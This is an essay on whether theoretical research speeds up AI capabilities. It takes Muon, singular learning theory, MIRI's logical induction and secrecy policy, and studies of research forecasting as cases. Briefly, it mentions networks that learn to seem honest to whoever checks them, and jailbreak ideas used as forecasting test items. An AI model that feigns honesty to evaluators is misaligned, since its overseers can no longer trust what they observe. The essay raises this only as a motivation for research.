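Carlson and colleagues had already derived similar updates from theory in 2015, for other kinds of network and with a slower calculation. In 2022, a group tried the idea on ordinary networks and found that it did worse than a well-tuned older method. The 2024 theory may have made usable an idea that researchers had failed to exploit for nine years. But the speedrun was also new in 2024, and it gave engineers a test they trusted. We can't tell which of the two made Muon possible.

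### From a contest to trillion-parameter models

Muon spread quickly. Liu and colleagues used it to train Moonlight, a 16-billion-parameter model, on 5.7 trillion tokens (*MuonAll*, 2025). *Turbo-Muon* (2025) lists Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large Chinese models from 2025, among those that adopted it. In 2026 DeepSeek used Muon to train its largest model on 33 trillion tokens, citing faster convergence and greater stability (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026).

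Muon needs each matrix whole, but large training runs split matrices across many chips, and engineers had to solve this problem first. For an 80-billion-parameter model, *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes gathering the pieces of a matrix on one chip, doing the calculation and sending the results back, while collecting the pieces of the next matrix. It reports that this roughly halved the time each optimizer step took.

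Estimates of the saving vary a lot. They all use AdamW, the standard variant of Adam, for comparison.

| Source | Estimate | Approximate reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Twice the compute efficiency | 50% of the computation |
| *Fantastic Optimizers and Where to Find Them* | 30–40% speedup per step, for Muon and similar optimizers | 23–29% of the steps |
| *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* | 10–15% fewer tokens | 10–15% of the data |

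The figure for Liu and colleagues comes from *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026). *Fantastic Optimizers and Where to Find Them* compared Muon with carefully tuned rivals on models of up to 1.2 billion parameters, and found that Soap, another optimizer, overtook Muon when there was a lot of data relative to the model's size. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025), by Essential AI, also combined Muon with maximal update parametrization. Even a 10 percent gain is worth having on a $100 million training run.

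Bernstein and Newhouse had hoped that choosing the right geometry for each layer would lead to "more stable, scalable and indeed faster training". They were right about the method but didn't say how much faster training would be, or when. A forecaster could have identified the method from their paper and still had good reason to bet against it. Jordan described the field as full of optimizers that were claimed to beat AdamW but were never adopted. When he wrote up Muon, nobody yet knew whether it would work for models with more than 20 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of data.

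### Muon may work for a different reason

The theory that inspired Muon may not explain its success. In *Muon is Not That Special*, Shumaylov, Da Costa and colleagues (2026) built a deliberately absurd optimizer called Kaon, which replaces the strengths with random numbers. In the four-weight example, Kaon might give one pattern a strength of 0.3 and the other a strength of 1. The predicted fall in the loss would then be 4 × 0.3 + 2 × 1 = 3.2, little more than half of Muon's 6. Yet Kaon did almost as well as Muon when training models of about GPT-2's size.

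Shumaylov and colleagues also tried an optimizer that removed the largest strengths and left the others unchanged. It beat plain gradient descent but not Muon, so removing the largest strengths helps but isn't enough to match Muon. They attribute Muon's success to step sizes that suit its updates, and conclude that the exact geometry is practically irrelevant. Their experiments don't show that this holds for the largest models. Like Muon, Kaon keeps the patterns and changes only their strengths, so the theorists were probably right that an optimizer should treat weights as matrices.

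Other theorists have been trying to explain methods that engineers already use. *Muon with Finite Newton-Schulz* (2026) notes that Muon's success prompted a fast-growing body of theory about when it converges. Most of that theory treats the inexactness of the Newton–Schulz shortcut as an error to control. The paper examines whether the inexactness could be an advantage, which nobody had in mind when they chose the shortcut for its speed.

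### What singular learning theory measures

Classical statistics mostly deals with models in which each setting of the parameters makes different predictions, but in a neural network different settings can make the same predictions. For example, if a network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another, weights of 2 and 3 give the same output as weights of 1 and 6. The statistician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory for such models and set it out in a 2009 book.

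Its central quantity is the learning coefficient, *λ*. As *ε* approaches zero, the volume of the set of weight settings whose loss is within *ε* of the minimum shrinks in proportion to *ε* raised to the power *λ*. With a single weight *w*, this volume is a length. If the loss is *w*², it stays below *ε* while *w* is between −√*ε* and √*ε*, so *λ* is 1/2. If the loss is *w*⁴, the limits are plus and minus the fourth root of *ε*, so *λ* is 1/4.

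| *ε* | Length of the range for *w*² | Length of the range for *w*⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 0.00000001 | 0.0002 | 0.02 |

When *ε* falls by a factor of 10,000, the range for *w*² shrinks by a factor of 100 and the range for *w*⁴ by only 10, so the coefficients are 1/2 and 1/4. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) explains that a network with *d* weights has a coefficient of *d*/2 if the data determine all of them, and that every direction the data leave undetermined lowers it. A low coefficient means that many nearby settings of the weights work about equally well, and in this sense the solution is simple however many weights the network has.

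Watanabe's theory describes an idealised learner that weighs up every possible setting. Given *n* training examples, this learner approximately favours the kind of solution with the lowest value of

*n* × loss + *λ* × ln *n*

Suppose a detailed solution has a loss of 0.50 per example and a coefficient of 10, while a simple one has a loss of 0.51 and a coefficient of 4.

| Training examples | Detailed solution | Simple solution | The learner favours |
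|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 569 | 538 | The simple solution |
| 10,000 | 5,092 | 5,137 | The detailed solution |

The preference switches at about 5,100 examples, although neither solution has changed. This may explain why networks sometimes acquire an ability suddenly.

Two networks may behave identically on the training data even though one has learned to be honest and the other to seem honest to whoever is checking. Alignment researchers therefore hope to predict which solution training will select. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), suggests tracking the loss and the learning coefficient during training, and asks which conditions steer a network towards one outcome or another.

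Another question in the agenda is whether the coefficient can predict sudden changes in "downstream capability or honesty". An engineer who could predict and steer changes in capability would have little use for the part about honesty. Any method for selecting honest solutions might also select skilful ones, if someone could identify what distinguishes skilful solutions.

### Using the theory to measure and steer

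Watanabe's coefficient describes a model's best weights overall, which nobody can find for a large network. Lau and colleagues (2025) defined a local version for the solution that training reaches, and a way to estimate it by sampling nearby weights. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) applies the local coefficient to grokking, in which a network memorises its training data and much later starts to do well on new data. Researchers have also used the local coefficient to mark stages of learning in small transformers.

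*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* applies the approach to much larger models. Researchers can repeat these measurements automatically for every part of a network and every stage of training. But they can't tell from a change in the coefficient alone which computation has changed, so they still need the slower, hand-built explanations of mechanistic interpretability.

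The mathematics is far from complete. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives only upper bounds on the coefficient for some very simple networks. An earlier formula did not apply to those networks, and where it did apply, its answers were sometimes far from known values. Real optimizers also differ from the idealised learner, and a theory that leaves out the optimizer can miss large differences between solutions. In one small network, gradient descent and AdamW reached solutions whose coefficients for the same block of weights differed thirtyfold, according to *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026).

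*Patterning* (2026), which describes itself as the reverse of interpretability, comes closest to steering. Its main tool is the susceptibility, which measures how a network's internal structure responds to a change in the training data. Someone who knows these responses can choose a structure and look for data that will produce it. One of the paper's targets is the local learning coefficient, because it helps determine which of several equally accurate algorithms the idealised learner favours.

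This is a plausible route for spillover. Developers already put much effort into choosing training data, so they could easily use a method for identifying which data would produce a useful structure sooner. The method would have to be cheap and work on models far larger than those in which researchers understand the structures well.

### Two forecasts

In the 2026 argument over AI-aided mathematics, a sceptic said that theory had a poor record in deep learning, with maximal update parametrization as the exception. An optimist replied that fully understanding singular learning theory might lead to new optimizers. The sceptic compared theorists to growth economists, whose policies did not cause 150 years of American growth.

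Muon makes the sceptic's claim look too strong. By the time of the argument, developers had used it in several very large models, and its inventors had drawn directly on a theoretical paper. The sceptic could reply that Muon succeeded because it won a contest, and that its theory may be wrong about why it works. That reply reasonably supports the claim that theorists don't understand deep learning very well, but it does little to support the claim that they haven't affected it, since a mistaken theory can still lead engineers to a better optimizer.

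The sceptic may still be right that this rarely happens. Maximal update parametrization and Muon are two successes from a period in which theorists published thousands of papers on training.

The optimist's forecast describes how singular learning theory might improve training but not when, and it assumes more theory than the other two cases needed. Yang and colleagues could not explain why their method was useful, and Bernstein and Newhouse may have misunderstood why theirs was. If singular learning theory does improve training, it could do so well before anyone fully understands the theory.

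Both of the successful theories gave engineers exact changes to make, such as dividing a learning rate by 16 or setting the strengths to 1, and engineers could see the result in the loss. They can't yet derive such a change from the learning coefficient. Lowering the coefficient isn't a goal in itself, because a network that has learned very little can also be simple. Somebody has to specify which simple solutions are useful before an optimizer can guide a model to one.

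Singular learning theory would have a convincing success if developers used it to choose the data or design the optimizer for a large model, and that model cost less to train than an equally good one made with well-tuned AdamW or Muon. That cost would have to include estimating the learning coefficient. A public contest like the NanoGPT speedrun could provide an early sign for very little money. Failure is harder to establish, because one bad optimizer wouldn't rule out a better one. A forecaster would have to set a deadline, such as the end of 2030, and allow for companies that keep their methods secret.

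Researchers could also copy the test that Shumaylov and colleagues used on Muon by replacing the estimated coefficient with random numbers or with something much easier to measure. If training went just as well, the coefficient would not be the reason for the improvement. The improvement would still be a spillover if the theory had led engineers to the method.

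## Logical induction and MIRI's decision to stop publishing by default

Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. Engineers couldn't apply it as directly to networks they were already training as they could maximal update parametrization and Muon. Researchers at MIRI published it in 2016, after trying to make sure that it wasn't dangerous. In 2018, MIRI decided to keep most of its new results private, partly because it is so hard to tell what such insights might lead to.

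### Uncertainty that thinking can remove

Someone who wonders whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7 can find out just by calculating, whereas nobody can learn how a hidden coin landed just by thinking. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) calls uncertainty about things like the digit logical uncertainty and points out that ordinary probability theory can't handle it. By the rules of probability, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, that follows from the rules of arithmetic, just as 1 + 1 = 2 does. A reasoner who followed these rules perfectly would therefore have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2 before doing any calculation.

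Any real AI system has limited time to think, so one that reasons about its own program will be uncertain about itself in this way. MIRI's researchers wanted a theory of how such a reasoner should behave.

### Beliefs as prices

"Logical Induction" describes a reasoner that runs a market in mathematical statements. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 75 cents means the reasoner thinks the statement is 75 percent likely to be true. Each day, a theorem prover adds to a list of proved statements, the reasoner sets new prices, and traders buy or sell at those prices.

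A trader is a program that takes the day's number, *n*, and all the prices so far, and outputs how many shares of each statement to buy or sell. It is efficiently computable if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

Some shares may never pay out, because some statements can be neither proved nor disproved. To value a trader's holdings, Garrabrant and colleagues consider every way of labelling statements true or false that fits the theorems proved so far and the basic rules for "and", "not" and similar words. A trader beats the market if its losses never exceed some fixed amount under any of these labellings, while its possible gains have no limit.

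Traders can profit without knowing which statements are true. If shares in a statement and its negation cost 40 cents each, a trader can buy both for 80 cents, and the pair is worth $1 either way. A trader that could do this every day would make unlimited profits, so a logical inductor has to learn to price the pair at about $1.

The criterion relaxes an argument that Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti made in the 1930s. They showed that a person whose probabilities break the rules of probability will accept a "Dutch book", a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Avoiding every Dutch book would require knowing every theorem, because a bookmaker who knew a theorem the person didn't could always win. Logical inductors have to resist only the strategies that a program can find efficiently.

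### Pricing distant digits of pi

Suppose that each day traders can buy a new claim that a certain digit of pi is a 7. The digits are so far into pi that no trader can calculate them in time. About one in ten is a 7, and no efficient program can find a pattern in where the 7s occur.

If the reasoner always charges 15 cents, a trader can sell one share of each claim. After 1,000 claims, the trader has taken in $150 and paid out about $100, a profit of about $50. If the price is always 5 cents, the trader buys instead, spending $50 and receiving about $100. The profit grows without limit in both cases, so a logical inductor can't keep either price. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that its price for each new claim converges to 10 cents.

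The trader also has to limit its risk. If it sold 1,000 shares at 15 cents before the theorem prover had settled any of the claims, and all of them turned out to be true, it would lose $850. It can avoid this by never having more than one unsettled share at a time. Its profits then grow more slowly, but still without limit.

Once the theorem prover works out a digit, the price of a claim about that digit moves to $1 or $0. If somebody found a quick way to predict every hundredth digit, a trader could use it to make money until the prices reflected the method.

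Logical inductors can also learn to believe statements long before anyone proves them. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy's work with Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often produced formulas without proofs. Once Hardy had verified enough of them, he could reasonably trust the next one before checking it.

Garrabrant and colleagues also require traders to change their orders gradually as the price changes, which lets the reasoner have sensible beliefs about its own prices. For example, the statement "this statement costs less than 50 cents today" is true at 49 cents and worth $1, so everyone should buy it. At 50 cents it is false and worth nothing, so everyone should sell. If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling, no price would be stable. Gradual changes guarantee a price at which buying and selling balance.

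### Why the algorithm is impractical

Garrabrant and colleagues also give an algorithm that meets the criterion. It combines all efficient traders into one firm, in which each trader has a limited budget. In simplified form, the first trader on the list gets half the firm's money, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on. Each day the algorithm searches for prices that limit how much the firm can gain. The limit is 50 cents on the first day and halves each day after that, so the firm never gains more than $1 in total. If any trader could make unlimited profits, even a tiny stake in its trades would make unlimited profits for the firm, so no trader can.

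This proves that logical inductors exist, but the guarantee is very weak in practice. The hundredth trader gets 1/2¹⁰⁰ of the money, so it could make more than 10³⁰ dollars before the firm's gain reached $1. The reasoner could therefore take an extremely long time to stop making the mistake that this trader exploits.

No program can calculate in advance how long a logical inductor will take to become confident of a theorem. If one could, mathematicians could determine whether any statement was provable by running the inductor for that long and checking its confidence in the statement. Logicians have shown that no program can decide this for every statement.

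Garrabrant and colleagues called their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", but hoped its methods would eventually lead to useful ones. Their precedent was Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction, which combines the predictions of every program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to simpler ones. No computer can do this exactly, but many practical methods also combine the predictions of several models and give more weight to the accurate ones. This resemblance doesn't show that engineers got the idea from Solomonoff.

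They also suggested a more specific use, which they called purely speculative. An AI system working on Goldbach's conjecture, a famous problem about primes, could consult a logical inductor to learn which other mathematical facts were probably related. That would have been an advance in capabilities, so they had identified a possible route for spillover, though they didn't predict when it might happen.

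### The check before release

Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, recalled that the group "tried paranoidly" to make sure logical induction "wasn't dangerous" before releasing it. MIRI quoted this in its 2018 announcement but did not describe how anyone had checked. The group was evidently satisfied, because it published the paper in September 2016 and a shorter version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), the following July.

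The algorithm is slow because of how it works, so a careful check could have established that nobody would gain much by running it. But someone might still have read the paper and thought of a faster algorithm, as Garrabrant and colleagues hoped, and the check could not have ruled that out. Salamon found the caution striking for a result that involved only a moderate amount of mathematics and no practical engineering.

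### The 2018 argument

Nate Soares, who led MIRI, described its work as "deconfusion", which means learning to think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense. He wrote that a few years earlier nobody could write down any theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements, and now people could. That excited him more than any particular theorem or algorithm in the logical induction paper.

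Soares first argued that concepts clear enough to make powerful AI safe might also help people build it. He cited "strong historical precedent" for deep insights having unexpected uses. He claimed only that spillover was quite plausible, and a few good precedents are enough to support that, even though they are a biased sample.

His next premise was that researchers can rarely tell which further ideas an insight will lead to within five or ten years. He concluded that MIRI should be cautious about releasing results and might have to delay for a very long time. It could always publish a result later, when it understood the consequences better.

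This conclusion depends on learning something useful during the delay. MIRI's researchers could develop an idea privately and see where it led, but they couldn't see what other people would do with it. In number theory, forecasters needed somebody else to think of public-key cryptography, and decades of private work on primes might not have helped them.

Soares's two analogies suggest different policies. Interval arithmetic lets someone who knows that a number lies between 3.9 and 4.1 work out that its square root lies between about 1.97 and 2.03. It doesn't speed up any calculation, so Soares thought MIRI should spread results like it as widely as possible. He was much less sure about spreading results like probability theory.

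Logical induction resembles both interval arithmetic and probability theory. Its algorithm is like interval arithmetic because it provides guarantees but requires a lot of computation. The idea behind it, that a reasoner can learn by letting simple programs bet against its beliefs, is more like probability theory because it could change how researchers think about learning. A result can therefore be risky to share because of the ideas it inspires, even if it is safe to share as a tool.

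Soares thought the worry mattered less if AGI was near. If deep learning was already close to producing AGI, MIRI's theories would have little time to influence capabilities, and most of their effect would come from applying them directly to deep learning systems. But his colleagues disagreed about how near AGI was, and he did not want a policy that was safe only if AGI came soon.

Some of his other reasons had little to do with forecasting. Researchers had reported that they held back from whole areas of thought when they expected to publish, and that they thought more freely at closed retreats. Writing for outsiders also took time, and he saw little demand for the results, noting that machine learning researchers "aren't running around using logical induction". These reasons could justify the policy even if the risk of spillover were tiny, but they support letting researchers skip writing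 papers more than they support keeping finished results secret.

### What secrecy cost

MIRI expected to pay for the policy in five ways:

- It would be harder to attract and evaluate new researchers.
- Researchers elsewhere would make slower progress without MIRI's results.
- MIRI would get less feedback from them.
- Donors would have less evidence that the work deserved support.
- Keeping secrets would take effort and strain relationships.

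Soares expected these costs to be substantial, but he still thought the policy would speed up MIRI's own research considerably.

Readers discussed the decision under *On MIRI's new research directions* (Bensinger, 2018), a forum post linking to the announcement. One reader thought secrecy was a very bad way to build a research field but made sense for a group concerned only with its own progress. A student planning a dissertation on related problems worried about duplicating work MIRI had already done. Another reader pointed out that people who might join MIRI in five years were learning from its publications, and suggested that MIRI post rough notes once it was confident a subject was safe, which would take much less time than writing papers.

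A reader who knew biosecurity supported the argument about inhibition. Biosecurity researchers also avoid publicly discussing some dangers, in case it gives somebody ideas, and this reader agreed that having to separate what one thinks about from what one discusses is a real drawback.

### What became of logical induction

As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published a practical use of logical induction in machine learning or automated mathematics, though a search could easily miss one under another name. Theorists still value logical induction. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls it the "crown jewel" of research on logical uncertainty, and Levine presents it to mathematicians as one answer to that problem.

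The closest link to machine learning may be *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025), which discusses logical induction as related work. But it traces markets in reinforcement learning back to John Holland's "bucket brigade", which predates logical induction by decades. Garrabrant and colleagues also cite a 2012 learning algorithm that bets on events in a similar way. If engineers adopt a market-based learner, logical induction may deserve some of the credit but may not have saved much time.

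Researchers have also used betting to test language models. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) asked a model 14 questions about a stock on a given day, for each of 100 combinations of stock and day. A bettor could have exploited inconsistencies in the model's forecasts for a guaranteed profit averaging about 0.2 percent of the money staked. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) describes a program that adjusts forecasts to remove such opportunities. The program made forecasts more consistent in the ways it targeted but did not reliably make them more accurate. Both projects resemble logical induction, but Ramsey and de Finetti's much older argument could have inspired them just as well.

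Automated mathematics has advanced by a different route from the one Garrabrant and colleagues imagined. In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) gave general-purpose language models a few simple tools and a budget of $50 per attempt. The models settled 147 of 492 open conjectures about sequences of whole numbers, though most of these conjectures had probably received little attention. These models can already suggest which facts might be relevant to a problem, the job Garrabrant and colleagues had proposed for a logical inductor.

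### What became of the research MIRI kept private

The private research MIRI began in 2017 aimed at new foundations for AI that would be easier to align than gradient descent. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that this project had "largely failed". He and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. Soares didn't know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the problem or flaws in the theory. His assessment did not cover logical induction, which was already public.

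Most of MIRI's other research was still private in 2020, but it published some theory. This included Cartesian frames, a framework for thinking about agents, and infra-Bayesianism, a theory of reasoning when the truth may not be among the hypotheses being considered.

Secrecy may have been necessary despite the failure, since a project can fail to make AI safe and still contain an idea that would make AI more capable. But because the work was private, outsiders could not help find out which of Soares's three explanations was right, and another group could repeat the same mistakes.

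MIRI has since moved away from this kind of research. According to *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, it supported the 2017 projects only on a smaller scale in 2021 and 2022, then made policy and communications its main focus. MIRI (2024) confirmed the change in May 2024. Later that year, a staff member replying to a forum post by Roko said that some alignment research continued, "though much less than before".

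The strategy update also reports an autumn 2023 poll of most of MIRI's researchers, in which the median forecast for the arrival of AGI was nine years. That is much shorter than the roughly 17 years that a mathematics paper typically takes to reach a patent, if it ever does. By Soares's own reasoning, the case for withholding abstract theory had weakened, unless AI shortens the wait for such theory to find a use.

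### What ten years can show

Ten years without a known use is weak evidence that logical induction is harmless. Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 results like it will eventually be used, after an average wait of 17 years. If the chance of a first use is the same each year, about 90 of the 200 will be used within ten years. That leaves about 910 unused results, of which about 110 will be used later. A result that has gone unused for ten years therefore still has about a 12 percent chance of eventually being used, down from 20 percent at the start.

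Theory about trained networks should be put to use sooner. If 190 of the 200 uses came within ten years, only 10 of the remaining 810 results would be used later, and the chance that an unused result would ever be used would fall to about 1 percent. Ten years without a known use would then be fairly reassuring, as long as companies were not using the result in secret.

A known use of logical induction in capabilities work would confirm that this kind of theory can help capabilities, but it would not be enough to judge MIRI's decision either. That also depends on how much sooner the use came because MIRI had published. Logical induction is also an unrepresentative test, because MIRI released it only after deciding that it looked safe. If it stays unused, MIRI's check may have worked, or nearly all such theory may be harmless.

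The results MIRI withheld would be a better test, but outsiders don't know what they are or how many exist. If secrecy prevented a dangerous advance, the public record would look the same as if there were nothing to prevent. Historians could judge the wartime secrecy about fission because many of the withheld results later became public. If MIRI published its private results with their original dates, researchers could look for the same ideas in later work on capabilities. A match would show that a result had been useful and roughly how long it took others to find it.

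## Tests of how well people and models predict which research will matter

MIRI kept results private partly because Soares doubted that anyone could tell what an insight would lead to. Nobody seems to have tested that doubt on alignment theory, but researchers have tested forecasts about AI experiments, patents, clinical trials and grants. The forecasters often beat chance, but their task was easier than predicting spillover because they already knew which use to look for.

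### Guessing which idea will work

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of ideas from AI conference papers and asked which idea in each pair would do better on more benchmarks (standard tests). A pair might be two ways of tricking a language model into breaking its rules. The descriptions of the ideas left out all results. At least one idea in each test pair dated from after June 2024, when the training data for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 ends, so the model couldn't have learned the answer in training.

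For 45 of the pairs, Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 researchers who work on language models, five for each of five topics. About two thirds had published on the topic they judged. They spent an average of nine minutes on each pair, and the majority view in each group of five counted as the group's prediction.

| Forecaster | Pairs | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, majority of five | 45 | 48.9% |
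| Best expert on each topic | 45 | 60.0% |
| GPT-4.1, trained on 6,000 earlier pairs | 45 | 64.4% |
| The same model, all test pairs | 1,585 | 77.0% |
| The same model, unpublished ideas | 33 | 63.6% |

The experts did no better than chance. Each agreed with the panel's majority 75 percent of the time, little more than the 69 percent expected if all five had answered by tossing coins.

The comparison between the experts and the model uses a small sample. The model got 29 of the 45 pairs right and the experts got 22, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points for each. On the unpublished ideas, which the model could not have seen online, it got 21 of 33 right. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8 percent of the time. The result on all 1,585 pairs is much more reliable, and it shows that a model can learn something from past experiments about which new ones will succeed.

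Even without this training, GPT-4.1 showed some foresight, scoring about 52 percent on a test where random guessing would score only 25 percent. Wen and colleagues concluded from its score that models without the training only guessed at random, but they scored models more strictly than people. A model saw each pair of ideas twice, once in each order, and had to pick the right idea both times. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) uses the 25 percent baseline for this kind of scoring.

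Mule and colleagues trained a much smaller model on results from public leaderboards for language tasks. It picked the better idea 77.1 percent of the time, compared with 61.1 percent for GPT-5. On leaderboards from other areas, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, its score fell to 45.7 percent, about the same as GPT-5's 46.0 percent. Before training, it had scored under 4 percent in these other areas, so much of what it learned carried over.

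### Guessing how much an idea will help

Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked five recent models to estimate scores, which requires predicting how large a difference will be as well as which option will win. Other runs of the same models had proposed changes to programs for eight old machine learning competitions, with tasks such as identifying dog breeds or predicting taxi fares. The forecasting model saw the current program, its score and the proposed change, and estimated the new score. The researchers ran 269 of the changes and compared the results with the estimates.

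The best forecaster, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, predicted the right direction for 82 percent of the changes. Its estimates accounted for about half the variation in the results (*R*² = 0.49). If the results follow a bell curve, picking this forecaster's top-ranked idea would on average gain 70 percent (√0.49) as much as picking the best idea. The same calculation gives 36 percent for the weakest of the five models, which had an *R*² of 0.13.

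All five underestimated large effects. When a change had an effect of two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically predicted about 1.2. This matters for spillover because a few large effects may account for much of the expected harm. Accuracy also varied a lot between competitions. Opus 5.5's *R*² was 0.94 on detecting toxic comments and 0.39 on dog breeds.

These tests apply to alignment theory only after somebody has turned it into a specific change. Once Bernstein and Newhouse's theory had become a working optimizer, a model could have estimated the optimizer's effect on the loss. A model given only a theorem about idealised reasoners has no program to compare it with, so it would first have to find a use for the theorem. None of these tests measured that ability. There is also no training data equivalent to 6,000 pairs of alignment theorems with known effects on capabilities.

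Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, came closer to testing whether models can think of what comes next. They gave a model a research community's papers up to a certain date, asked for up to five ideas that the community would pursue, and had another model compare these with later papers. They repeated this 624 times across 52 topics. Older Qwen2.5 models beat GPT-4.1, but they also made broader forecasts, and Li and colleagues couldn't tell how much of their advantage came from this. A broad forecast such as "researchers will study more efficient attention" is more likely to come true than one that describes H3. A test of spillover forecasts would have the same problem unless it required forecasters to name the route and the date.

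### Which papers will reach a patent or a clinic

In *Measuring the Commercial Potential of Science*, Masclans, Hasan and Cohen (2024) trained language models on the abstracts of scientific papers to predict whether a paper would later be cited by a patent that its owner paid to renew. They treated renewal as a sign that the owner expected the invention to be worth something. They trained a separate model for each year from 2000 to 2020 using only earlier data, so each prediction used only information available when the paper was published.

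Given one paper that a renewed patent cited and one that none did, the models scored the cited paper higher 82 percent of the time on average, and 73 percent of the time in computing. This measure is called the AUROC, and random guessing would score 50 percent. Masclans and colleagues then used abstracts alone to score 5.2 million papers from American universities. Renewed patents cited 15.6 percent of the papers in the top quarter, more than twenty times the 0.7 percent in the bottom quarter. But even in the top quarter, about five papers in six had no such citation.

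To test whether authors could raise the models' scores by advertising their work, Masclans and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite 50,000 abstracts to sound more commercial. The scores barely changed, and the subject mattered more. In mathematics, words such as "algorithms" and "optimization" were typical of papers with high scores, and "algebra" and "conjecture" of the rest. In computing, "theory" was one of the words typical of papers with lower scores.

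Most alignment theory would therefore get a low score, and for the next few years that would usually be right. A low score is weaker evidence about later decades. Papers cited by renewed patents received their first such citation after an average of 3.5 years. A paper that is first used after twenty years counts as unused in the training data, so the models learn to give similar papers low scores. A model trained this way in 1940 would have given a low score to number theory, which Hardy thought had no practical use. Some low scores are wrong even over short periods. A 2012 paper from the California Institute of Technology, about controlling a system whose parts communicate with delays, scored in the bottom quarter, but a renewed patent has cited it.

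Hutchins, Davis and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting translational progress in biomedical research*, gave their system more information. It predicted whether a clinical trial or treatment guideline would ever cite a biomedical paper, using data that included the paper's subject headings, how often other papers had cited it in its first two years, and what those papers were about. The system was right 84 percent of the time.

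That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because only about 18 percent of the research articles published in 1995 received a clinical citation within twenty years. Someone who always answered "no" would be right about 82 percent of the time. Hutchins and colleagues also report the F1 score, which does not count correct "no" answers. It combines the share of flagged papers that reached clinical work with the share of papers reaching clinical work that the system had flagged. A perfect score is 1.

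| Information the system used | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Whether the paper was about people, animals or molecules | 0.08 |
| The same, plus whether it concerned a disease, drug or treatment | 0.36 |
| All of this, plus two years of citations | 0.56 |
| All of this, plus every citation so far | 0.68 |

The subject headings alone did no better than flagging every paper, which would score between 0.3 and 0.4, though they might have done better with a different cutoff. Most of the predictive power came from who cited the paper. A laboratory paper's chances rose when papers about human diseases and treatments began to cite it.

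A similar signal probably exists for alignment theory. If engineers who design optimizers start to cite a theorem, it has become more likely to be used in training. But a theorist deciding whether to publish doesn't have this information, because a result attracts citations only after it is public, and two years of citations later it is too late to keep it secret.

Hutchins and colleagues also compared their system with 985 expert ratings of whether a paper's results could eventually have a large benefit for human health. Predictions of clinical citations based on these ratings had an F1 score of 0.52, compared with 0.68 for the system. The comparison is a little unfair to the experts, because they weren't asked to predict citations, and important papers can lack clinical citations. The papers that founded the study of the body's daily rhythms, for example, earned a Nobel Prize in 2017, but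 no clinical article had cited them.

Where a paper's authors work is one useful signal available before publication. In the study of 101 basic science papers that promised a medical use, papers with an industry author progressed to human testing at about ten times the rate of the others, according to *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings*. Companies may have caused the progress or may just have chosen promising work to join. Either way, an alignment paper written with a developer's engineers is probably more likely to find a use soon than one written without them.

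### The dispute over grant reviewers

Grant reviewers have to judge research before anyone has done it. In 2015 the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha examined more than 130,000 grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded between 1980 and 2008. Expert panels had given each proposal a percentile score, with lower scores being better. Among proposals from the same field and year, and after adjusting for the applicants' earlier success, a score about ten points worse was associated with 15 percent fewer citations and 14 percent fewer patents. Another economist, quoted in Science News' *A peer-reviewed study finds value in peer-reviewed research*, concluded that reviewers have some ability, on average, to judge proposals.

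In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) analysed the same data and reached a much less favourable conclusion. They objected that many of the older grants had scores too poor to win funding today. They kept the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better and checked how well the scores separated grants with above-average citations from the others. The AUROC was 0.54, barely better than chance, and the scores explained about 1 percent of the variation. Of the 1,987 grants with the best possible score, 17 percent led to no citations.

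Both findings can be true, because a slight tendency for better-scored grants to produce better results is easy to detect in data on over 100,000 grants but helps little in choosing between two good proposals. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* suggests that reviewers may be able to recognise the top 2 percent and the weak proposals but not to rank those in between. It adds that the top 2 percent may have done well because famous scientists attract both good scores and citations. Li and Agha adjusted for past success, which reduces this concern but does not eliminate it.

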